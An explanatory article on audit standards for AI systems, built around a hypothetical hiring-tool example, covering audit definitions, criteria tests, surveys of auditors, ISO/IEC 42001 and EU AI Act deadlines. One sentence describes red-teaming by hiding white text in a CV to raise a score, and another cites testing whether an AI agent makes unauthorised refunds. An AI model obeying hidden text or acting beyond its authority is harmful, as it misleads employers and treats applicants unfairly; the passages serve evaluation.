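# Quality Standards for Third-Party Algorithmic Audits

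## What a third-party algorithmic audit is

An algorithmic audit examines an automated system, or the organisation behind it, to determine whether it meets stated requirements. The systems range from statistical tools that rank job applicants to the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither built the system nor uses it, and reports to people who have not seen the evidence. Some jurisdictions now require such audits. The practice is young and takes most of its vocabulary from two older ones, auditing company accounts and auditing organisations against quality and safety standards.

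The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the usual general definition of an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026): a systematic, independent and documented process in which an auditor gathers objective evidence and evaluates it to determine how far the organisation under examination (the auditee) fulfils the audit criteria. These criteria are the requirements with which the auditor compares the evidence, and they can come from a statute, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal to adapt financial auditing to AI, adds that each criterion must allow the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain.

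### The five parts of an audit

In a hypothetical case, an employer with 6,000 applicants a year buys a scoring tool from a software vendor. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100 based on their CV and answers to a questionnaire. Recruiters interview people who score 70 or more and seldom look at the rest. The vendor trained the tool on records of past applicants to other companies and updates it several times a year. The employer hires an outside firm to audit the tool.

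Accountants have a standard for this kind of work, ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit's conclusion gives people who did not see the evidence. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of ISAE 3000. Its terms fit the hiring case as follows.

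| Part of the audit | Term in ISAE 3000 | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Practitioner | The outside firm |
| Auditee | Responsible party | The employer, which decides how to use the scores |
| Subject matter | Underlying subject matter | The scoring of applicants for the employer's vacancies |
| Criteria | Criteria | For example, a limit on how far interview rates for men and women may differ |
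| People who rely on the report | Intended users | Applicants, the employer's board, perhaps a regulator |

The vendor does not appear in the table, although it holds much of the evidence. That complicates most audits of purchased software.

Readers count as part of the audit because nobody can judge whether criteria are suitable without knowing who will use the result. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, advises auditors who cannot identify the actual readers to accept the work only if they can identify a typical one. A job applicant wants to know whether the tool will treat her fairly, while the employer's finance director may care more about whether the people it selects stay in the job. A criterion written for the finance director could be precise and well tested but useless to the applicant.

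The definition allows either the audit firm or the auditee to do the measuring. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* calls it direct assessment when the firm runs its own tests on the scoring tool. In indirect verification, the auditee does the testing and submits the results, and the firm judges whether that work was good enough. Direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, while indirect verification is more efficient for large organisations that already have internal audit teams. An auditor can combine the two.

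### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself or pays someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer or other interested party examines a supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an independent auditing organisation, a category in which ISO includes certification bodies and government agencies. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives AI examples of each type of auditor: a company's own AI ethics team, a public body that checks a product for bias as part of buying it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it examines a medical AI tool before sale.

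An audit by an outside firm is still a second-party audit if the employer asks the firm to check whether the vendor has kept to its contract and the firm reports only to the employer, because the firm is then acting for a customer. The audit is third-party if the firm instead examines the employer's own use of the tool against stated criteria and reports to people outside both companies.

People disagree about what counts as a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues note that some would call a consultant hired and paid by the auditee a third party, while others would deny that such a consultant provides external oversight. People also disagree about journalists and academics who test a system without its owner's cooperation. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, count researchers and civil society groups as external auditors. They treat as an audit the investigation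 by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that it is not conventionally an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* follows them, since the kind of audit it describes requires formal access.

The narrower usage has some merit. An outsider with modest data can show that a system has a fault, but an examiner generally needs to see much more to support the conclusion that the system meets a requirement.

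### Evaluations, inspections and other neighbours

People use "audit" loosely for several activities that resemble one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations and verification. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit may draw on both, but a qualified party carries it out systematically to give assurance. A researcher who measures how often a hiring tool gives higher scores to people who later perform well has evaluated the tool. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes three conditions for an audit from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the same level as the requirement.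 Under the third condition, a requirement on a whole system calls for a test of the whole system. The researcher's study might be excellent research without meeting any of these conditions.

In red-teaming, people attack a system to see how it fails. A red team might hide white text in a CV to find out whether it raises the applicant's score. If it does, the team has found a definite weakness, but even twenty failed attacks are hard to interpret unless someone has specified which attacks the tool must withstand.

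An impact assessment identifies who a system might affect and how, and usually produces an open-ended list of risks. In 2018 Facebook engaged the non-profit organisation Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues cite this as a third-party audit. It would qualify under the definition in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* only if it ended in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, that others could act on. That definition is more useful here because a reader cannot tell from a list of risks whether a requirement has been met.

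Certification is the award of a mark or certificate, usually based on an audit. For example, the US Green Building Council awards its LEED label to buildings for their environmental design. An auditor can also report without certifying anything. A regulator's inspection, such as an FDA visit to a drug factory, is even closer to a third-party audit, and ISO groups the two together. In practice, an inspector acts under public authority, often in response to a complaint or an estimate of risk, while a private audit firm works under a contract.

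A benchmark score, a system's result on a fixed set of test items, is the evaluation that people most easily mistake for an audit. Suppose a vendor reports that its tool picked out the better performer in 82 of 100 pairs of past employees. The figure may be accurate, and any competent person may be able to reproduce it, but an auditor cannot draw a conclusion from it because nobody has stated how high it should be or for which jobs. Now suppose the tool is required to get at least 80 pairs right in every occupation for which the employer uses it. The auditor breaks the result down by occupation, finds 74 for nurses, and reports a failure. The measurement has hardly changed, but the auditor can now compare it with a requirement. That requirement must also be definite. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000, vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria,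 so "the tool should be reasonably accurate" would not qualify.

### Outputs, process and controls

Even with firm criteria, two auditors can examine different aspects of the same company. An audit can examine the system's outputs, here the scores and the interviews that follow from them. It can also examine how the system was developed, including where the training records came from, what tests the vendor ran and what it did with the results. Or it can examine the organisation's controls, such as who may change the cut-off score, who handles complaints and who must approve an update. ISO's guidelines deal mainly with these controls, through the management system, which is the set of policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives.

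Sources use the term "audit" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that also cover the process. Davis and colleagues describe a scheme by Mökander and colleagues that divides an audit of generative AI into audits of the model, the application built on it and the provider's governance. Both schemes separate how a system behaves from how people manage it.

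A company can do well on one subject and badly on another. Suppose the criteria allow a gap of up to five percentage points between the interview rates of men and women, require a documented source for all training data, and require a manager's approval for any change to the cut-off. In the first year, 30% of men and 29% of women reach 70, so the outputs pass. The process and the controls both fail, because the vendor cannot say where a third of its training records came from and any recruiter can move the cut-off without asking. A year later, the vendor has documented the source of all its training data and the employer has locked the cut-off, so the process and the controls pass. The vendor has also updated the tool and tested it for bias, as its procedures required, but it ran the test on applicants for a different kind of job. The outputs now fail, because the tool passes 30% of men and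 19% of women, a gap of 11 percentage points.

The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a test method that it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji and colleagues note that this claim did not address the legal challenges to how the company had collected its images of faces. Testing the system's outputs would not have examined that process, even if the results were perfect.

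Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system or organisation from a part of it. Davis and colleagues give an example from medicine, a study that set out to audit systems for classifying melanoma but reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity (the share of actual cases it detects). The equivalent in hiring would be to test the scores but ignore the recruiters, who might be overriding the scores for some applicants and not others.

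### What the firm must settle before it tests anything

Much of this can go wrong before the auditor looks at any scores, so ISAE 3000 sets conditions for accepting the work. The auditor must first establish that the parties have suitable roles, that the subject matter is identifiable, that the criteria are suitable and will be available to readers, that the necessary evidence is likely to be available, and that the work has a rational purpose. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) calls for a statement of who selected and funds the auditor, and recommends that experts contribute while the scope, test plan and acceptance criteria are still open. For the hiring tool, these points amount to roughly the following questions.

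- Who chose the firm, who pays it, and has it ever helped to build or run the tool?
- Who will read the report, and what will they decide on the strength of it?
- Is the subject the tool as the vendor sells it, or the tool together with the employer's cut-off and its recruiters' habits?
- Which version, which vacancies and which months does the audit cover?
- Which requirements apply, who chose them, and can applicants read them?
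- What result would count as a failure?
- Will the vendor, which has no contract with the firm, hand over its training and test records?
- Will the firm run its own tests or check the vendor's?
- Does the team understand both statistics and recruitment?
- How much confidence should the conclusion give, and what change to the tool would put it out of date?

The question about failure has to come early because someone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can make it fit them. The question about who chose the requirements bears on the audit's purpose. ISAE 3000 treats a rational purpose as more likely when the intended users helped select the criteria.

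An auditor should be especially wary of the scope an auditee proposes. The auditor may examine one aspect of a larger subject, provided the report does not give the impression of covering the rest. When Wilson and colleagues audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, they examined a single product, and they wrote in their 2021 paper that stating what they were not auditing mattered as much as stating what they were. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text also suggests that the auditor consider whether the auditee has left out something more significant and less favourable. If the employer offers its office vacancies for audit while most complaints concern its warehouses, the firm should ask why. If the employer's restrictions would prevent the firm from reaching any conclusion, the standard requires the firm to decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law obliges it to go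 ahead.

### The quality of the system and the quality of the audit

These questions concern the quality of the audit, which is separate from the quality of the tool. An audit that carefully examines a discriminatory tool and fails it is a good audit. If the auditor is careless, a fair tool may still receive a correct pass, but readers have little reason to believe the result. Most readers see only the conclusion, so they cannot tell a careful pass from a careless one unless they know how the auditor reached it.

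One ISO test of an audit is whether auditors working independently of one another would reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. The test is necessary but rather weak, because two auditors can miss the same problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. In 2019 it measured them and found that the software misidentified Asian and African American people as much as 100 times more often than white men. Raji and colleagues count the earlier omission as an audit failure, separate from the failings of the software. An auditor of the hiring tool would make the same mistake by reporting a single interview rate for all 6,000 applicants, even if the tool turned out to be fair.

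## How audits differ today and why

ISO's test is that two auditors who independently examine the same hiring tool should reach similar conclusions, but at present they might not examine the same thing. *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, describes audits that range from suggestions for good practice to forensic examinations of a system. The forum's four UK regulators, which cover competition, financial services, data protection and communications, interviewed 14 experts and held two workshops. Some of the people they consulted feared a "wild west" in which anyone could sell audits without any check on quality.

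An auditor can give assurance against criteria that apply to a single client, as long as the criteria are definite and readers can see them, though readers cannot then compare that audit with any other. The regulators therefore went slightly too far when they concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards can provide only advice, not assurance.

Researchers also disagree about who counts as a third party. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, reserve the term for people who have no contract with the auditee, so they would call the outside firm that examines the hiring tool a second-party auditor. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, would call it an internal auditor for the same reason, a label they apply even to the "independent auditors" who examine large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. One study's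 count of third-party audits may therefore leave out every firm that another study would include.

### What auditors reported in 2022

Costanza-Chock and colleagues carried out the first broad survey of algorithmic auditing. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or directly related to algorithmic audits, held ten interviews with leading figures, and sent a questionnaire to contacts at all 189 organisations. Of the 152 people who answered, only 56 had taken part in an audit, and most of the statistics on audit practice come from 43 to 46 of those 56. Ninety of the 152 were in the United States.

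More than three-quarters of the auditors said they assessed a system's accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, and about as many assessed the quality of its training data. Only about half looked at the company's engineering process, or at whether people could report harm and appeal decisions. Fewer than 40% tested how well the system resisted deliberate misuse. An auditor with these habits would probably check the hiring tool's scores for bias but might never ask whether a rejected applicant can contest her score.

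Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standardised framework and set of tools. Most built their own, often for one kind of use, which other auditors had little chance to copy or criticise. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied audit results. Several said confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more, although 82% of respondents supported at least some public disclosure in principle.

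Three-quarters of the respondents described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present, and 1% thought it sufficient. The auditors ranked cost and companies' reluctance to undergo any audit as their two biggest barriers. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the audit firm Parity, said many legal teams believed a company had some protection if it did not know how much its models discriminated. Eighty per cent of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee did not make.

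Of the respondents, 47% wanted the law to define what an audit entails, while 53% preferred standards and guidelines. O'Sullivan worried that a law requiring "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses to supply them. Cathy O'Neil, who heads the audit firm ORCAA, worried that legislators would define audits too narrowly.

### What has changed since

Several places now have regulation, so the complaint that it is absent is out of date there. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, and the Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms. As Verma and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to show that they comply, in some cases through an outside body.

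Methods have converged much less. In August 2026 Davis and colleagues published a review of system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with one another and with the people and systems around them. For the hiring tool, such an audit would follow a score from the vendor's model to the recruiter's decision. The reviewers searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. They kept the 58 that proposed, carried out, supported or reviewed an audit of an AI system beyond the model itself. At least two of the three reviewers voted on each document, and all three discussed any disagreements.

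Of those 58 documents, 38 proposed or outlined a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. More than half specified no auditor role. In those that used the word "auditor", it could mean an employee, an external third party or an outsider working with the company, and they usually gave no qualifications for the role. Across the whole set, the reviewers counted more than 28 approaches, including frameworks, scorecards, simulations and mobile apps.

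The criteria varied just as widely. The reviewers found 33 distinct qualities that the audits claimed to assess, with an average of seven per document and 18 in one case. Technical performance appeared in 69% of documents, fairness in 31%, and oversight, meaning who has the authority to make and overrule decisions, in 7%. Some of these qualities overlap. One group of researchers, for example, used "trust" as a heading for fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. Only about a third of the documents gave a discrete outcome such as a pass or fail, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

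That last figure and the 7% from the 2022 survey do not form a trend, though they are similar, because the survey counted auditors who said they used a standard framework, while the review counted documents that cited a standard. The review also drew mainly on academic databases, so it is better evidence of what people propose to call an audit than of what paying clients receive.

### Many principles, few tests

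Audits vary this much even though guidance is plentiful. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 390 tools for AI audits, counting checklists and frameworks as well as software, and reports interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Nearly half of the tools were meant to help auditors set or manage standards, including 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and 41 checklists or other self-assessments. Only 8% of this group included code or data. An auditor of the hiring tool can therefore find many documents that call for fairness, but few that specify which applicants to count or which rates to compare.

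About 30% of the tools measured or explained a system's performance. Far fewer helped auditors discover harms, and only two helped them communicate their results. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop paper based on interviews with 35 practitioners and a slightly larger collection of tools, adds that evaluation methods often work in only one language and don't account for context. That would matter to an employer whose applicants write in several languages.

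The practitioners filled the gaps themselves. A government auditor described finding and combining open-source tools, which took enough expertise to know what to look for. Others doubted the tools they had. The most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Ojewale and colleagues note that critics consider such estimates easy to misuse and possibly unsuitable for judging whether a procedure is fair, but that official guidance often recommends such tools. Someone at a civil society organisation asked, "What are we auditing for?", and was uneasy about how readily legislators were adopting the word "audit".

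### Who audits, and for whom

Each group of auditors takes its answer to that question from an older profession. The table shows roughly how each might audit the hiring tool.

| Auditor | Who usually commissions or funds the work | Likely focus in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | The employer or vendor | Policies, approvals and test records that could support a formal opinion |
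| Specialist audit firm | The employer or vendor, often because of a legal requirement | Interview rates by group and the vendor's bias tests |
| Commercial law firm | The employer or vendor | The risk of losing a discrimination claim |
| Academic | A university or research funder, sometimes the vendor | A hypothesis about bias, perhaps with a new method |
| Journalist or campaign group | Readers, donors or foundations | Rejected applicants and the results of test applications |
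| AI evaluator | A model developer or a government | The behaviour of any general-purpose model inside the tool |

Accountants train to give opinions that outsiders rely on, and they can face large claims if those opinions are wrong. This makes them cautious about the word "assurance". *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell AI assurance. But Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, said that none of the four largest accounting firms was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models change over time and may respond differently to the same situation. Other suppliers use the word more freely, and Kissin found that some of what they sold as assurance was light-touch advice or a check against a single law.

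Specialist firms such as ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI work case by case, and the client can have a large say in what they examine. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired ORCAA and later announced that the audit had found no bias in its assessments. According to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the two companies had reportedly agreed to examine only one use of the software, so the audit did not cover the assessments that used facial analysis. Even if ORCAA audited the agreed use carefully, the announcement could still mislead readers about how much of the software had been examined.

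Even among lawyers, audits differ greatly depending on the client. Birhane and colleagues compare Luminos.Law, which advises companies and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", with Foxglove, a non-profit that represents people harmed by technology. A company may learn a great deal about its legal risk from a confidential review, but the review gives no assurance to anyone outside. Foxglove investigates systems to challenge them in public, and its cases helped end the use of an algorithm to grade A-level exams in the UK.

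Academics need to publish, and many treat a new audit method as a contribution in itself. This helps research but also adds to the number of methods. Journalists look for harm and usually work from outside the company. One told Ojewale and colleagues that inside access could be "a trap" because the company controls what the visitor sees, and that a system's outputs were the right place to look because they affect people's lives. An accountant could not give an opinion on the same company's controls without inside access.

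The newest group evaluates the most capable general-purpose models, often under an agreement with the developer. Its members tend to come from machine learning and security research, and they usually measure something specific, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. Brundage and colleagues treat such measurements as only one input to an audit. They argue that auditing frontier AI companies takes expertise from many disciplines, and that people without formal accreditation should be able to contribute technical analysis in a limited role.

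### Which audits had consequences

Birhane and colleagues also asked what happened after an audit. They reviewed 341 academic studies published from 2018 to 2022 and the work of selected law firms, consultancies, news organisations, civil society groups and government bodies. They sorted the academic studies into audits of products, models and algorithms; audits of datasets; "ecosystem" audits of the communities and institutions around a system; and commentary on auditing itself. The word "accountability" appeared in 14% of abstracts in the product group, 9% in the dataset group and a third in the ecosystem group, which had only 15 abstracts.

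Journalism had the clearest effects. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to regulatory action, including a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. Civil society groups often succeeded through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The UK's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The effects of academic audits were often unclear, although companies improved their facial analysis products after *Gender Shades* audited them. The researchers could seldom establish that consultancies' audits had any effect.

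They attribute an audit's success more to its specificity than to its timing or the type of auditor. An audit that identifies a company and the changes it should make is harder to ignore than one that describes a general problem. The auditor's relationship with the people affected also mattered.

These findings need some care because the researchers chose prominent organisations outside academia, and consultancies may have prompted changes that nobody disclosed. Visible consequences are also a poor measure of audit quality because they favour audits that find fault. An auditor who correctly passes a fair hiring tool may change nothing. The same five researchers also wrote the survey of audit tools, and in both studies they treat accountability as the main purpose of an audit, whereas an accountant might put reliable information for readers first.

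### Purpose, method and threshold

Some of these differences concern what question an audit should answer, and for whom. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, is an example. ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold the tool, judged it by a different conception of fairness and so denied harmful bias.

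Two such claims can both be correct, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B go on to reoffend. The tool flags 500 people in group A, of whom 400 reoffend, and 300 in group B, of whom 240 reoffend. A flag is therefore right 80% of the time in both groups. But among people who do not reoffend, the tool wrongly flags 100 of 500 in group A (20%) and 60 of 700 in group B (about 9%). A judge may care most about whether a flag is reliable, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged. An auditor could not use more testing to decide whose concern to prioritize.

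Auditors can also agree on the question but disagree on the method. To find out whether the hiring tool treats men and women differently, one auditor might analyse its results for last year's applicants, and another might submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. Real applicants differ in many other ways, so the cause of a gap is hard to identify. Pairs of invented CVs avoid this problem, but a practitioner interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues warned that altered inputs may not resemble anyone who uses a system.

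Auditors with identical measurements can still disagree over the threshold. Suppose both auditors find that 40% of men and 33% of women reach the interview stage. If the criteria allow a gap of at most five percentage points, the tool fails. US recruiters commonly use a "four-fifths" guideline, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 82.5% of the men's, so the tool passes.

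A shared standard could remove most of the disagreement over how to audit similar systems. For hiring tools, it could specify which applicants to count, how to treat missing data and what records to keep. It could not sensibly prescribe the same tests for every system. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum points out that companies retrain some models weekly or daily, and that others adapt on each user's device. A single test that suits a fixed scoring formula would be of little use for either kind of model. This is one reason to write methods for particular uses. In the 2022 survey, 73% of respondents also wanted oversight of AI audits to be decentralised and specific to each industry.

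A standard can also set the threshold for a given use, although someone must first decide how much error or inequality is acceptable. A threshold that suits one use may not suit another. A film recommender that misses one suitable film in ten may be excellent, but a cancer screening tool with the same miss rate may be dangerous. Differences in purpose are the hardest to remove because applicants, employers and regulators need to know different things. A legislature can choose one purpose for a compulsory audit, and a standard can require every auditor to state whom the audit is meant to inform.

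Agreement on a standard achieves little if its wording leaves these choices open. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, studied ASB 018, a US standard for testing software that analyses DNA evidence. Forensic laboratories use the software to estimate how strongly a crime-scene sample points to a particular person, and must test it before using it in casework. The researchers examined five public reports of such tests and found that all five could count as compliant. The standard's writers had wanted laboratories to restrict their use of the software where tests showed that it failed, but none of the five laboratories set limits based on failures. The standard left key terms undefined and required laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they could do with little or no testing.

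In at least two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. Five reports are a small sample, and they were not third-party audits in ISO's sense because the laboratories were testing software for their own use. But an outside auditor could exploit the same wording. If a standard told auditors only to "consider" differences between men and women, the firm examining the hiring tool could report interview rates of 30% and 19% without saying whether the tool had failed.

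## Criteria: what a system is audited against

All five DNA laboratories could count as compliant with ASB 018 because its wording ruled out so little. Accountants try to catch this problem by testing the criteria before an audit begins. Under the tests that the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued alongside *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

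### Five tests of a criterion

The employer in the hiring case might ask the audit firm to confirm that "the tool is fair". Or it might require the share of women who score 70 or more to be within five percentage points of the share of men who do, in each occupation and each six-month period. The table applies the five tests, as ICAEW defines them, to both criteria.

| Test | What the criterion must do | "The tool is fair" | The five-point limit |
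|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Lead to conclusions that help readers make decisions | Fails, because an applicant cannot tell what a pass means for her | Passes for readers worried about sex discrimination, but not for those worried about age |
| Completeness | Leave out no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion | Fails, because it names no factors | Fails on its own, because it ignores accuracy |
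| Reliability | Let similarly qualified auditors reach reasonably consistent results | Fails | Passes once it says whom to count |
| Neutrality | Lead to conclusions free from bias | Fails, because the employer can pick the most flattering meaning | Depends on who chose the limit, and when |
| Understandability | Lead to clear conclusions that readers will not interpret in very different ways | Fails | Passes, if the report explains that the limit compares all applicants and not equally qualified ones |

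The five-point limit is much better, but precision alone does not make it suitable. A tool that scored applicants at random would meet the limit, because roughly equal shares of men and women would reach 70. The auditor needs at least one more criterion, such as a minimum accuracy in each occupation.

The limit is also less reliable than it looks, because whether a tool passes can depend on whom the auditor counts. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for nursing jobs. All the men finish the questionnaire, but 100 women abandon it and receive no score. Of those who finish, 300 men and 243 women score 70 or more. An auditor who counts every applicant finds that 30% of men and 24.3% of women reached 70, a gap of 5.7 points, and fails the tool. If the auditor counts only applicants with a score, the women's rate rises to 27%, the gap falls to three points, and the tool passes.

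Neutrality is the hardest quality to judge from a criterion's wording. The employer may have chosen five points after learning that its own gap was 4.8, or proposed a criterion about sex because its results by age were much worse. An auditor can find this out only by asking how the criterion came about.

ICAEW leaves the relative weight of the five tests to the auditor's judgement. However, criteria that are unsuitable for a fuller opinion are also unsuitable for a limited assurance engagement, in which the auditor says only that nothing wrong came to their notice.

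Laws can also fail the tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". ICAEW suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same subject could both count as properly prepared under the law. Under Article 15 they could, because the vendor might report that its tool ranks 82% of pairs of employees correctly and call that appropriate, or report 74% for nurses and call that inadequate. When a law is this loose, ICAEW's solution is for the auditee to write a "basis of preparation" that explains how it has applied the law and why. The auditor then uses both the law and this document as criteria. This makes an audit possible but gives the auditee a say in what it must achieve.

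### What a management-system certificate covers

Many criteria specify how a company must run its work rather than how well its system must perform. The best-known example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. A company that meets it has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews for its AI work.

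*Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1* (2026), an online guide, describes how a company gets certified. The company first defines which systems, roles and data its management system covers. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their impact on people. It then writes a Statement of Applicability, where it justifies including or excluding each of the 38 controls in an annex to the standard. A certification body (for which ISO/IEC 42006 sets separate requirements) audits the company in two stages, the first mostly on documents and the second on whether staff follow them. The certification body returns for surveillance audits in the next two years and recertifies the company in the third. The evidence includes model documentation, impact assessments, controls over each stage of a system's life, and the management of AI components from other companies.

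If the hiring tool's vendor applied for a certificate, the auditor might ask for the tool's impact assessment and trace several recent updates from proposal to release. Suppose the vendor's own procedure requires a bias test before each update, and the auditor finds no test for two of nine updates. That finding is useful because nobody knew how those two updates affected applicants, but the auditor could reach it without learning whether the tool favours men.

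A certified vendor can therefore still sell a harmful tool. The standard requires a company to decide which risks it will accept, but it doesn't set the limit. The vendor's managers could comply with the standard by recording that women may score lower than men, deciding to tolerate a gap of up to 15 percentage points, and approving the next update after a test finds a gap of 11 points. The certificate might also cover a different product, because the company defines the scope. And a sound procedure can miss a fault, as when the vendor tested its tool on applicants for the wrong kind of job.

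According to ICAEW's guidance, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is not suitable for assurance on its own, although it is widely recognised and companies obtain certificates against it. Someone must first convert it into control objectives specific to the company. The same reasoning applies to ISO/IEC 42001, a closely related standard. For example, "the company manages risks to job applicants" would become something like "nobody can release an update until a named manager has seen a bias test on applicants for the same occupation".

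The case for auditing the process is strongest where systems change often. If a vendor updates its tool several times a year, auditors who measure March's version may learn little about June's. A procedure that staff reliably follow applies to every update, including future ones.

### Criteria with a threshold

A performance criterion is a result that the system must achieve, regardless of how the company achieves it. Examples are the five-point limit and the requirement to rank at least 80 of 100 pairs correctly in every occupation. A tool that misses either one fails, even if its paperwork is good. Readers can also compare two tools that auditors have tested in the same way, but they can't compare tools using management-system certificates.

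But each numerical threshold suits only one use. Standards bodies write for many industries, which helps explain why they prefer process requirements. A threshold also does not cover matters such as whether applicants can appeal, unless it measures them.

Procedures and thresholds work better together as criteria. For example, a rule can require the vendor to measure the gap before every update and to withhold any update with a gap above five points. An auditor can check the vendor's records to see whether staff followed the rule and can also repeat some of the measurements.

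The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which are programs that can take actions by themselves. Its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives a similar example from finance. The risk is that an agent issues a refund it has no authority to make. The control objective is that the agent uses only approved tools and stays within its transaction limits. A tester then attempts unauthorised actions, and the report records the acceptance criteria along with the findings. The example sets no numerical threshold, and AIUC leaves the financial institution to decide whether the result is good enough.

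### The main published sets

The leading published criteria for AI mostly stop at the same point.

| Criteria | Who writes them | What they cover | Do they set a pass mark for the system's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | How an organisation manages its AI | No |
| Harmonised standards for the AI Act | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | Not settled while drafting continues |
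| NIST's AI guidance | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Risk management, security and evaluation practice | No |
| SOC 2 | American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) | A company's controls over its information systems | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Controls on AI agents, with regular outside tests | Not in its requirements |

The European standards have the most legal force. The AI Act classes many recruitment tools as high-risk. Before putting these tools on the market, providers must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. Such a standard could therefore give "appropriate level of accuracy" a definite meaning.

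Work on the EU's AI standards was still under way in late 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness in how the standards bodies develop them. That openness affects the standards' quality as audit criteria, because ICAEW presumes that established criteria are suitable if they are relevant to readers' needs and come from law or from recognised experts who follow a transparent process.

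The providers' duties themselves have also been delayed. An amendment this year postponed those for recruitment and the Act's other listed high-risk uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). Duties for the remaining high-risk systems, such as AI inside regulated products, follow in August 2028. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. For the listed uses, the amendment left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give Brussels more time.

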